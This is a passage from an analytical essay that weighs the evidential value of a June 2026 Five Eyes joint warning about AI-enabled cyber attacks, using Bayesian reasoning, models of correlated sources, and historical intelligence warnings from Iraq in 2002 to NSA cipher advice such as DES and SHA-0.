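Agencies might also gain from more outside checks. Escudé (2023) modelled a sender who gathers information in private and has limited scope to misreport it. The receiver treats each claim as sceptically as possible, and the sender benefits when more of her claims are verifiable. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could give agencies a similar benefit by examining the basis for a warning and publishing its opinion.

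### What the June statement cost its authors

Agencies that sign a joint public warning could lose credibility, secret sources, good relations with governments and firms, or money from their own budgets. For each of these, a reader should ask whether the loss would be greater if the warning were false, and whether the June signatories suffered it.

An agency risks more credibility when it makes a more precise claim. Suppose it gains 2 units from a warning, perhaps because more companies follow its advice, and loses 10 if people discover that the warning was wrong. If the wording is so vague that people would discover an error only 10% of the time, the agency loses an average of 1 unit when a warning is false. That is less than the 2 units it gains, so it benefits from warning whatever it believes. If the warning names an event and a date, and people would discover an error 80% of the time,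 the agency loses an average of 8 units when the warning is false. It then benefits on average only if it thinks the claim is more than 75% likely to be true. A reader of the dated warning could therefore infer that the agency is at least 75% confident, even if it gave no probability.

The June statement is much closer to the vague case, because the signatories gave no date by which their claim could be proved wrong. They would also share the blame for a false alarm, since each agency could point out that five others had agreed. But six officials put their own names to the text, and Richard Horne, who leads the NCSC, would find it awkward if 2027 passed quietly after he had told company boards that they had only months.

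The risk of exposing a source is greater for true warnings than for baseless ones, so it doesn't make a warning more credible. An agency with an informant in a foreign laboratory could lose that informant by saying too much, a risk that an agency without one doesn't face. If an agency gave up a source to warn the public, that would be impressive, but mainly because the public would then see the evidence. The June signatories revealed nothing that could have exposed a source.

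Naming a company or a model would have made friction more likely, but the signatories named neither. They also recommended AI as a tool for defence. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes executives of Check Point and Absolute Security, which both sell protection against such attacks, in support of the statement. The signatories did press software vendors to make their products secure by default. Some vendors may resent that, but they would resent a true warning about as much as a false one.

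*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) lists five practical actions, all for companies to take. The agencies did not promise to replace their own old systems by a certain date or to pay for anyone else to do so. They may well be spending heavily in private, but readers can't give them credit for spending they can't see.

Some commentators gave the statement extra weight because such statements are unusual. Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent* called it rare. The security firm IOActive, which sells the kind of testing the agencies recommend, wrote in *The Five Eyes AI Shift in Cyber Risk Statement* (2026) that such joint statements "are not issued lightly". Rarity would matter if it meant the agencies seldom raise false alarms, but the joint format was rarer than the message. In May the NCSC had told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave",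 a flood of security updates as AI helps people find old flaws. Horne also gave a public lecture about threats to critical infrastructure five days before the joint statement.

The complaint that the text reads as machine-written has some basis. The authors repeatedly say what something is not before saying what it is, as in "AI is not a future consideration – it is already here." They also explain twice, in almost the same words, that success comes from getting the basics right, acting quickly and making security part of business strategy. But officials wrote like this long before chatbots, so the style doesn't settle who drafted the text. It also doesn't make the claims less likely to be true, because the time officials spend on prose was never evidence for what they claim.

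The signatories therefore had little to lose by being wrong, so little backs their statement beyond a general wish to protect their reputations.

### How many sources six signatories are worth

If the June statement is weak evidence from any one agency, six agencies might still make it strong. That would require them to have reached the same view separately. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of partly dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and gave a formula for it:

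effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors. (In the witness model, r meant the probability that a witness is reliable.) At r = 0 the sources make unrelated mistakes, and at r = 1 they all make the same mistakes.

The formula is derived from how much averaging several estimates reduces error. Suppose six sources each estimate the same quantity, and each source's errors have a variance (average squared error) of 1. If r is 0.8, then 0.8 of that variance comes from mistakes that all six share, and averaging doesn't reduce it. The remaining 0.2 comes from each source's own mistakes, and averaging over six sources reduces it to 0.033. The average therefore has a variance of 0.833, the same as an average of 1 / 0.833, or 1.2, independent sources.

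| Correlation between errors (r) | Two sources are worth | Six sources are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

If r is the correlation between agencies' errors, any number of agencies together are worth at most 1/r independent ones. At r = 0.8, a thousand agencies would be worth less than two independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, found it surprising that adding an expert who is correlated with the others usually helps very little.

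The formula assumes that the sources have no shared bias, that they are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that their errors are normally distributed. None of these assumptions is quite true of the six agencies. The NSA, for example, had better access to the newest models than its partners. Expert errors in general may not be normally distributed either. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert estimates of quantities whose true values later became known, and found that very large errors were far more common than a normal distribution allows. He also found that agreement among the experts on a panel did not predict how well the panel performed. The formula is still a useful guide to the approximate size of the effect, but not to its exact value.

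Experts' opinions tend to correlate strongly. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts, 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. The lowest they cite is 0.60, among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many advertising pages it would sell each year, even though they all used the same five facts. These figures measure agreement between opinions, and good experts also agree when they are right, so their errors may correlate less. But Broomell and Budescu also found that the most important source of such correlations was how strongly the pieces of information themselves correlate. Agencies with entirely separate informants would still tend to agree if all those informants were describing the same few companies' models.

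For the June claim about future AI capabilities, an r of 0.8 or more seems reasonable. The signatories called their partnership "deep and transparent" and stressed that they share information about threats. Some of them had lost access to Anthropic's newest models and may have relied on American colleagues. The UK learned of the cryptographic discovery of December 2026 from the United States. Agencies that share reports can also repeat each other's mistakes, as several did over Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories, a story that came largely from one informant. For the June claims about what attackers already do, r should be lower, perhaps 0.5, because each agency hears from victims in its own country.

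A forecaster can combine the warnings by raising one agency's likelihood ratio to the power of the effective number. This is exact if each source reports the same normally distributed estimate and approximate otherwise. In the earlier example, a warning from one cautious agency had a ratio of 3 and raised the forecast from 20% to 43%. Six such agencies, if independent, would have a combined ratio of 729 and raise it to more than 99%. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the combined ratio is 6.6 and the forecast rises to 62%. At 0.8, the ratio is 3.7 and the forecast rises to 48%, only five points more than after one agency's warning. For a reader who had already taken account of Anthropic's April announcement, the June statement had a ratio of only about 1.25, and five more signatures would add a point or so at the same 0.8 correlation.

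If six agencies are worth 1.2 independent sources, a seventh Five Eyes agency would raise the figure to only 1.21. An equally accurate source whose errors were unrelated to theirs, such as a university group or a cyber agency outside the partnership that had run its own tests, would raise it to 2.2.

### Six reviews of one text

Counting sources may undervalue a joint statement, because any of the six signatories could have refused to sign. If a partner's analysts had known that the claim about "months" was nonsense, they would have had a chance to stop it, so six agencies examined the published text and let it through.

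This filter could be powerful. Suppose each agency's reviewers block 30% of false claims and, out of excess caution, 10% of true ones. After six independent reviews, 53% of true claims survive and 12% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The ratio for a single review is about 1.3. But reviewers who see the same reports will miss the same errors. If that makes the six reviews worth only 1.2 independent ones, the ratio is about 1.35, and the joint veto adds almost nothing to a single review.

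A reviewing agency also has to be willing to refuse to sign. An agency that withheld its name from a Five Eyes statement would annoy its closest partners, and journalists would ask why it was missing. Signing a vague text would do it almost no harm, so an agency with doubts would find it easier to ask for softer wording than to refuse. The June text repeats one sentence almost word for word, which is a small sign that the reviews were not very thorough, or at least that nobody thought the wording worth arguing about.

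Drafters can most easily get six agencies to agree by removing whatever one of them would dispute, which tends to be the specific claims. Each removal makes the text more likely to be true but less informative, because the agencies could sign what remains whether the danger was large or moderate. By June the NCSC had published a good deal of material more specific than the joint text. According to IOActive, Horne said in his lecture that about 75% of the incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure over the past year had apparent links to hostile states, and he cited the NCSC forecast for 2028. The joint statement includes neither the figure nor the date.

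This contrast suggests, but can't show, that consensus removed the details. The drafts are not public, and perhaps nobody ever proposed a date. The statement's warning that "The timeline is not years, it is months" is also as alarming as anything the NCSC published on its own that spring. If the negotiators did dilute the text, they removed the details that readers could check and kept the alarming language.

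Adding signatories can also give each one less reason to reveal anything. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, Kartik and his co-authors study several senders who could each disclose verifiable information but find it burdensome to do so. Under some conditions, each sender discloses less because the others might disclose instead, and the receiver can end up worse off than with fewer senders. For the six agencies, disclosure would put sources at risk and require work to clear material for release, and each could reasonably hope that a partner would do it instead.

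Readers may therefore learn more about a signatory's views from its own publications than from the joint text. For example, the NCSC did not need any other government's agreement to use the word "likely" for its forecast about 2028.

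## Public warnings whose secret evidence later came out

The June signatories have not released their evidence. But governments have issued many earlier warnings based on secret evidence, and the public has since learned whether the claims in some of them were true and, occasionally, what the evidence was. The cases below date from 2002 to 2024. Each claim is scored separately because a warning can be right on one point and wrong on another.

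### Iraqi weapons, 2002

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment, on Iraq. They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also judged that it had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, that it was making chemical weapons again and probably held up to 500 tonnes, and that it was developing drones probably meant to spread biological agents. They said it had also deployed missiles with longer ranges than the United Nations allowed. The British government had published a dossier the month before, claiming that Iraqi forces could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

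Both governments published their conclusions and kept their sources secret. Secretary of State Colin Powell then presented the American case to the UN Security Council with the director of Central Intelligence sitting behind him (Dylan and Maguire, 2022, *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*). Washington also used its intelligence to lobby the French and Canadian leaders but failed to persuade them. Within the US government, the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the claim about the nuclear programme.

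After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons. In March 2005 a presidential commission, the WMD Commission, published a *Case Study* of Iraq that compared the results with the original claims. The search had found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991, no stocks of biological agents, no mobile plants and no large stocks of chemical weapons. The commission wrote that the missile ranges were "just about the only thing" the agencies got right. In Britain, the Butler review of 2004 found that the government should not have published the 45-minute claim without explaining which weapons it referred to. The Secret Intelligence Service later withdrew the report behind the claim.

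The commission blamed poor collection and analysis rather than political pressure, and described defects that analysts could have noticed at the time. Virtually all the information on mobile biological plants came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who made it up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, he was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had defected. Germany's intelligence service controlled him, the CIA never had access to him, and his reports reached Washington through the Defense Intelligence Agency, which did not vet him. One analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on the confidence about biological ones, so his fabrications supported both claims. Powell's UN claim about biological weapons also depended mainly on Curveball, as the National Security Archive notes. Officials had serious doubts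 about him before the speech, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove weak material from it. The speech also used information from another informant whom the agencies had identified as a fabricator almost a year earlier.

The nuclear claim rested mainly on Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes. Analysts reasoned that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in ordinary rockets, which Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

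Some analysts treated other contrary evidence in the same way, as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. In Bayesian terms, they gave a likelihood ratio above 1 both to evidence that Iraq had weapons and to evidence that it did not, so no report could have lowered their estimate. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the president receives each morning, made matters worse by repeating the subject day after day. The commission noted that repeated reports look like confirmation even when they all come from the same source. Five reports from one informant should move a forecast no further than one report does, and learning that he is a fabricator should return the forecast to where it started.

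A decade earlier, the agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. The commission found that this surprise strongly influenced later assessments. The analysts in 2002 therefore started from a reasonable hypothesis, that Iraq was probably hiding weapons again, but in time they stopped testing it.

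### The financial-sector alert, 2004

On 1 August 2004 Tom Ridge, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, gave an unusually specific public warning, naming financial buildings in New York, Newark and Washington that al-Qaeda might attack. Within days officials conceded that much of the al-Qaeda surveillance behind the warning dated from 2000 and 2001. Two years later Dhiren Barot, who had scouted the buildings, pleaded guilty in London to conspiracy to murder.

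Ridge was right that al-Qaeda had studied the buildings, but he had little evidence that an attack was near, and no attack followed. The public could not have guessed from the warning's wording how little evidence there was, because specific details about targets make intelligence sound recent.

### The Sony hack, 2014

In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace stole data from the film company Sony Pictures and disabled thousands of its computers. The US government blamed North Korea on 19 December, in the FBI's *Update in Sony Investigation*. The FBI said that the malware resembled earlier North Korean malware, that internet addresses written into it had been in contact with known North Korean infrastructure, and that the tools were like those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. It said it could not share everything because it had to protect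 sources and methods.

Many outside experts did not believe the FBI's claim that North Korea had hacked Sony. Sam Glines, who ran the security company Norse, told CNN, in a report carried by KSL, that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible. Other experts in the same report pointed out that the code the FBI relied on had leaked long before, so any hacker could have used it. The researcher Scott Borg thought the attack was beyond North Korea's skill. *Doubts remain on North Korea role in Sony attack* (2014) reported a study of the hackers' language errors that suggested they were Russian speakers. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014) described a widespread suspicion that a disgruntled employee had helped.

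The security technologist Bruce Schneier was more careful. His *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?* (2014) called the published evidence tenuous but noted that the FBI had based its conclusion only "in part" on the three clues. He wrote that the NSA might have recordings of North Korean officials planning the attack, but that he could have written the same about Iraqi weapons before the invasion. He also quoted a researcher, Allan Friedman, who thought overconfidence was a smart strategy for the United States because it would make other countries expect to be caught. That gives the government a reason to accuse somebody even on thin evidence, which lowers the likelihood ratio of the accusation.

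The Christian Science Monitor's *Was North Korea behind the Sony hack* quotes an expert, Lewis, who accepted the FBI's conclusion because American agencies watch North Korea so closely. This was a reason to trust a particular agency on a particular subject, and it proved more reliable than the forensic objections to the FBI's conclusion.

More evidence came out in 2018, when prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* summarises the complaint. Investigators had traced connected email and social media accounts, aliases and shared code. The hackers reused some aliases and accounts from the Sony attack when they targeted American defence contractors, at times from North Korean internet addresses. The software they sent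 to the contractors contained the same distinctive data table as the software used against Sony. Prosecutors also linked the group to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and to WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017.

The FBI's claim is therefore well supported, though no court has tested it. The complaint came from the same government that made the accusation, but it contained details that independent security researchers could compare with their own records. It relied mainly on detective work, so any recordings the NSA had in 2014 are still secret. The doubters had judged the public clues fairly but read too much into the absence of better ones. Someone at 50% before the announcement could sensibly have stayed near 50% after reading the three clues, then moved up because the FBI had accused a government by name. Glines's word "unequivocally"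 ruled out that kind of partial confidence.

### Russian interference in the US election, 2016

On 7 October 2016 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) accused Russia of hacking American political organisations. In their joint statement, they were "confident" that the Russian government had directed the theft of emails, but said only that the publication of those emails on websites was "consistent with" Russian methods and motives (DHS and ODNI, 2016). They also claimed that only Russia's "senior-most officials" could have authorised the activity, as Morris (2016) reported in *U.S. Intelligence Formally Blames Russian Government for Campaign Hacking*. The agencies declined to blame the Russian government for attempts to probe state election systems.

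When DHS and ODNI publicly accused the Russian government of directing the hacking of US political organizations on 7 October 2016, they published no evidence. Donald Trump, then a candidate, said two days later that maybe there had been no hacking. By 16 December members of Congress, presidential electors and ordinary citizens were asking for more information, according to ODNI's *Statement on Requests for Additional Information on Russian Interference* (2016). The government released a technical report on 29 December, announced in the *Joint DHS, ODNI, FBI Statement on Russian Malicious Cyber Activity* (2016), and a longer public assessment in January 2017. Details that could persuade a sceptic came only in July 2018, when the special counsel Robert Mueller charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and named their units. In 2020 the Senate Intelligence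 Committee, which had a Republican majority, concluded that President Putin had ordered the hacking.

All the October claims hold up on this evidence, although the Russian officers, like Park, have never stood trial. The wording holds up too, because the agencies used a stronger word where they had more evidence and made no firm claim about the probing of state systems, which the Senate committee later attributed to Russia. Even without seeing the evidence, readers in October could have learned something from the differences between the claims.

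### The invasion of Ukraine, 2022

From November 2021 the US and British governments warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. US officials told reporters in December that Russia could assemble up to 175,000 troops for an offensive early in 2022. For weeks they said they did not know whether Putin had decided to invade. On 18 February President Biden said he was now "convinced" that Putin had, and that the targets included Kyiv (PBS, 2022). When a reporter asked why he was sure, he answered, "We have significant intelligence capability," according to Good Morning America.

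Private satellite companies published pictures of the Russian camps, so outsiders had some evidence. Dylan and Maguire found that, apart from such images and some confidential briefings, most of what London and Washington released before the invasion was general statements with the sensitive parts removed. Many people remembered Iraq and thought that politicians were spinning the intelligence again. President Zelensky, his advisers, and the French and German intelligence services doubted that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin would weigh it as they did.

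Russia invaded on 24 February, six days after Biden's announcement. The agencies had been less accurate about dates. Officials had thought an invasion on 20 January was likely, and Biden had told allies that an attack could come on 16 February.

American intelligence agencies were badly wrong about how Russia's invasion of Ukraine would go. Officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Merchant and Lee (2022), in *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion*, reported that the agencies had overestimated the Russian army and underestimated Zelensky and Ukraine. Analysts had counted Russia's tanks, planes and missiles, but Russia had not fought a major land war since the 1980s, and nobody had seen how its forces would perform in one. Some evidence pointed the other way, including private polls that found strong Ukrainian support for resistance. CNN's *US Intelligence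 community launches review following Ukraine and Afghanistan intel failings* reported that a small State Department bureau had judged Ukraine's strength more accurately. The same bureau had rejected the nuclear claim about Iraq, but two good calls picked out after the event don't establish that it is generally better.

Some officials told CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, that the Kyiv forecast was justifiable on the information available. That may be true, since a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong. Still, a minister deciding whether to send weapons before the war would have been better off with a correct forecast, and Senator Angus King argued that Washington could then have helped Ukraine earlier.

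The US also warned publicly that Russia might use chemical weapons. When Merchant and Lee wrote in June 2022, Russia had not done so, and the wave of cyber attacks that many feared had not come either. In May 2024 the US accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. A warning that something "might" happen, without saying when, can come true years after most people have dismissed it as a false alarm.

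### The Moscow concert attack, 2024

On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow told Americans it was monitoring reports of "imminent plans" by extremists to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and advised them to avoid such events for 48 hours. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Embassy in Moscow Warns of 'Imminent' Terrorist Attack* (2024) observed that outsiders could not tell which reports the embassy meant. The British embassy repeated the alert, and Crisis24's *Russia* (2024) noted that it also cited no specific intelligence. Readers who treated the two embassies as separate sources would have counted the American information twice. On 19 March Putin dismissed such warnings, saying they resembled blackmail.

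Three days later gunmen killed more than 130 people at the Crocus City Hall concert venue, and the Islamic State group claimed responsibility. The embassy had named the city, the kind of target and roughly the kind of attacker, but the attack came 15 days after the alert, well outside its 48-hour window. Anyone who took that window literally would have stopped avoiding concerts by 10 March.

The embassy's time window applied to its advice; the embassy never wrote that the attack would happen within that window. Three weeks after the attack, an American diplomat suggested that the warning might have deterred the group from striking on 8 March. The remarks appear in *On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow* (2024), which the U.S. Mission to the OSCE published. Outsiders can't check this, and the same explanation could excuse any failed warning. The fairest assessment is that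 the warning was clearly right about the plan but wrong about the timing.

The diplomat also said that the United States had privately given Russia "many" warnings about various threats since September 2023. The public knows about one of them because a massacre followed it, but cannot tell how many of the others were correct.

### The cases that never become famous

This whole list is affected by the fact that people remember a warning if a catastrophe or scandal followed, and tend to forget it if nothing happened. In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress warned that, unless governments acted, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The Register (2008) reported that one newspaper turned this into an attack that the United States could expect, while Congresswoman Jane Harman replied that it was "time to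 retire the fear card". No mass attack with nuclear or biological weapons followed, and few people now remember the forecast.

A fair record must also include dangers that the public was told nothing specific about. In August 2001 President Bush received a secret briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The public did not see it until 2004, and no official issued a specific public warning before the attacks of 11 September. In 2021 the agencies overestimated how long Afghan forces would hold out against the Taliban. That July President Biden reassured the public that a complete Taliban takeover was highly unlikely, and Kabul fell the following month.

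| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Specific public warning | Ukraine 2022, Moscow 2024 | Iraqi nuclear weapons 2002, terrorist mass attack by 2013 |
| No specific public warning | 11 September 2001, Kabul 2021 | Countless cases that nobody lists |

The likelihood ratio depends on all four cells. The bottom right cell is the hardest to fill because nobody has a list of the rumours that agencies investigated, found baseless and rightly kept quiet about.

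Suppose the cautious agency from the earlier example deals with 100 threats, 20 of them real, and the public remembers only the dramatic cases. These numbers are invented.

| | All 100 threats | Remembered threats |
|---|---|---|
| Warned, real | 12 | 10 |
| Warned, not real | 16 | 2 |
| Silent, real | 8 | 6 |
| Silent, not real | 64 | 0 |

Judging from memory, the public would think 10 of the agency's 12 warnings were right, or 83%, when the true figure is 12 of 28, or 43%. The remembered cases also lead to a second mistake that contradicts the first. They include 16 real dangers, of which 63% brought a warning, and 2 unreal ones, both of which did. The ratio of those two rates is about 0.6, as if a warning were evidence against the danger, when the true ratio is 3. If the public instead remembered scandals better than successes, and recalled 3 of the correct warnings and 8 of the false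 alarms, the agency would seem to be right only 27% of the time.

A forecaster therefore cannot get a likelihood ratio for the next warning from famous cases. These cases are still useful for learning how agencies go wrong, because inquiries after a scandal produce more detail than anyone collects about an ordinary success.

### Which claims held up

| Claim | What it was about | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
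| Al-Qaeda had scouted US financial buildings (2004) | A past act | Right |
| North Korea hacked Sony (2014) | A past act | Well supported, untested in court |
| Russia directed the email thefts (2016) | A past act | Well supported, untested in court |
| Iraq had nuclear, biological, chemical and drone programmes (2002) | Hidden capabilities | Wrong on all four |
| Iraq had missiles beyond the UN limit (2002) | A visible capability | Right |
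| Extremists planned to attack Moscow gatherings (2024) | A current intention | Right, judging by the later attack |
| Russia would invade Ukraine (2022) | A future act | Right |
| The invasion could come on 16 February (2022) | A date | Eight days early |
| Kyiv would fall within days (2022) | Future performance | Wrong |

The agencies did best on acts that had already happened. When Sony's computers failed, everyone knew that somebody had attacked them, and investigators only had to work out who. The hackers had left code, accounts and addresses behind. These verdicts are also the least certain in the table, because they rely largely on later evidence from the same government, whereas the Iraq Survey Group could search Iraq for the weapons.

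The cases only partly support intelligence officers' usual expectation that capability is easier to judge than intention. In Ukraine the agencies judged Russia's intention correctly but misjudged its capability, at least if capability means what an army can achieve rather than how much equipment it has. Sue Gordon, a former deputy director of national intelligence, suggested that analysts may have relied too much on counting Russia's military and cyber tools.

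Most of the correct claims were about things that were bound to leave traces. An invasion needs field hospitals, bridging equipment, spare ammunition and stocks of blood, and Dylan and Maguire ask why anyone would move all that for a bluff. People also have to know about an invasion to carry it out. Former officials told The Intercept (2022) that US intelligence had probably intercepted messages among lower-ranking Russians, because Putin's orders had to reach more and more people. In Iraq, only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons and stop the nuclear work. The United States had no embassy there, and UN inspectors had left in 1998. Weapons that no longer existed left very little to observe, so the analysts relied on what Iraq had done before.

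The number of separate sources also mattered, though not the number of agencies. Several countries' intelligence services believed that Iraq possessed banned weapons, and they were wrong. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, satellite pictures, intercepts and troop movements that journalists could watch all pointed to an invasion, and a mistake in one would not have caused a mistake in the others.

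Governments were trying to persuade people with the true claims as well as the false ones. Dylan and Maguire distinguish intelligence that a government shares in good faith from intelligence that it has collected and spun to influence outsiders. They find that London and Washington used both kinds during the Ukraine crisis, and the invasion warnings were still accurate. The June 2026 signatories openly wanted companies to spend more on security, which is therefore a reason to give their warning a lower ratio, but not to ignore it.

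If the signatories based "months" on tests of unreleased models, their evidence was like a count of tanks. Such tests can show what a model can do, but predicting how much harm criminals will cause with it also requires judging their skill and how well defenders will respond, the kind of judgement that went wrong over Kyiv.

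## Unexplained NSA advice on cryptography, 1975 to 2015

Claims about cryptography are easier to check than claims about hidden weapons or anonymous hackers, because anyone with enough mathematics and computing power can look for weaknesses in a published cipher. Since the 1970s the NSA has several times given advice about ciphers without explaining it, and university and company researchers have later worked out some of the reasons. These cases are the closest precedent for the warnings about AI, because they concern technical facts, they involve an agency that signed the June 2026 statement, and outsiders could test the advice once they knew enough. Outsiders can likewise test claims about secret AI models once public models become as good.

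The NSA also eavesdrops, so it sometimes gains when people use weak cryptography. Readers of its advice have to ask whether the agency would benefit from their being secure or insecure.

### The DES cipher

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, asked companies for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM submitted one, and the NSA evaluated it. The NBS published the cipher in 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits (zeros and ones) with a secret key of 56 bits. Much of its strength comes from eight fixed tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four.

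The cipher's tables were public, but nobody explained how the designers had chosen the numbers in them. At a workshop in September 1977, researchers objected that IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978). Many people suspected that the tables hid a trapdoor, a secret weakness that would let the NSA read messages. The committee's staff concluded that the agency had not tampered with the design, but they relied on a classified study that the doubters could not read.

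The likely reason for the secrecy emerged around 1990, when academic researchers published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in known places and has both encrypted with the same key. Before each table, DES combines the message bits with key bits, and a key bit of 1 flips the corresponding bit in both messages. This leaves the difference between the messages unchanged, so the attacker can follow it into the table without knowing the key. If the table often turns that difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can predict how it will pass through the cipher's sixteen rounds. Pairs of messages that fit the prediction then reveal parts of the key.

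Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, published the rules that he and his IBM colleagues had used to design the tables. Any given difference between two inputs to a table can come from 32 pairs of inputs, and no more than eight of those pairs may produce the same output difference. An attacker who predicts the output difference is therefore right at most a quarter of the time at each table. If the tables behave independently, a prediction that has to hold at 20 of them succeeds at most about once in a trillion tries. Other rules made the differences spread to more tables. The best attack by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir needed about 160 trillion chosen messages encrypted on the victim's own machine, which made it useless in practice.

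Coppersmith wrote that the IBM team that designed DES knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. Biham and Shamir noted in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the team had stayed silent for 18 years. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can check the published DES tables against his rules.

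It is less clear who deserves the credit. Dickie George of the NSA said in 2011, "We had to change the S-boxes" to withstand practical attacks (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). The Senate staff had written only that the agency "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes.

The short key was a weakness because an attacker can try every key, and each bit removed halves the work. The Senate staff found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", and Schneier says in *The Legacy of DES* that the agency cut the key by more than half. At a workshop in August 1976, most participants thought that a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could try every key in six months to ten years. The National Bureau of Standards estimated that year that a machine able to do it in about a day would cost tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before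 1990.

Most of the scientists the Senate staff consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years. The forecast was fair for ordinary attackers, but people used DES for much longer. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. A rich government could have built such a machine years earlier.

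The NSA had reasons both to strengthen DES and to weaken it. American banks and government offices were going to use the cipher, and the NSA recommended it to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, so a flaw that foreign mathematicians could discover would have hurt the United States. But some NSA officials wanted to limit the damage that a good public cipher would do to their eavesdropping. A short key suited them because at first only a few governments could afford the machine needed to exploit it.

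### The flaw in SHA-0

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string called a digest. People who sign a document electronically usually sign its digest. If a forger can find a collision, meaning two documents with the same digest, a signature on one will also be valid for the other.

In May 1993 NIST adopted the Secure Hash Algorithm, a hash function designed by the NSA. On 22 April 1994 NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a flaw that made the function less secure than they had thought, though still "extremely reliable". NIST published the correction that July in *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994). The correction added a single step, which shifts some strings of 32 bits by one place. NIST called the problem a "technical flaw" and did not describe it. The corrected version, SHA-1, became the standard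 in 1995, and cryptographers now call the original SHA-0.

At least some outsiders believed the announcement without seeing the flaw. In 1994, a contributor to Cypherpunks, a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, blamed the flaw on haste. The NSA had adapted an academic function and published the result within two years, whereas it claimed to have spent five years designing and analysing its own cipher, Skipjack.

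Chabaud and Joux confirmed the weakness four years later, in 1998. *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* described an attack that needed about 2^61 steps, while trial and error needs about 2^80, roughly half a million times as many. The attack exploited the way SHA-0 stretches each block of a message from 512 bits to 2,560. SHA-0 handles each of the 32 bit positions separately and in the same way, turning 16 bits into 80, so an attacker has only 65,536 patterns of changes to consider. Chabaud and Joux checked them and found 128 that met their main conditions. The extra step in SHA-1 mixes the positions, and against SHA-1 their method was no faster than trial and error. In 2004 Joux announced an actual collision in SHA-0, which had taken about 80,000 hours of processor time to find.

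Nobody outside the agency can be sure that its researchers had found this attack, but they had changed exactly the part of the function that it exploits. NIST's accompanying assurance that the correction restored the original level of security proved less reliable than the warning. In 2005 researchers found an attack on SHA-1 that was faster than trial and error, and in 2017 others produced a collision.

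In this case the NSA had reason to want the people it advised to be secure, because the US government was going to rely on the function and the Defense Department had approved it for signing some classified data. The NSA also had to admit a mistake in its own design, which it had little reason to do unless the flaw was real.

### The Dual EC generator

Software makes secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing several random number generators. The NSA backed one of them, Dual EC, although it was about a thousand times slower than the others.

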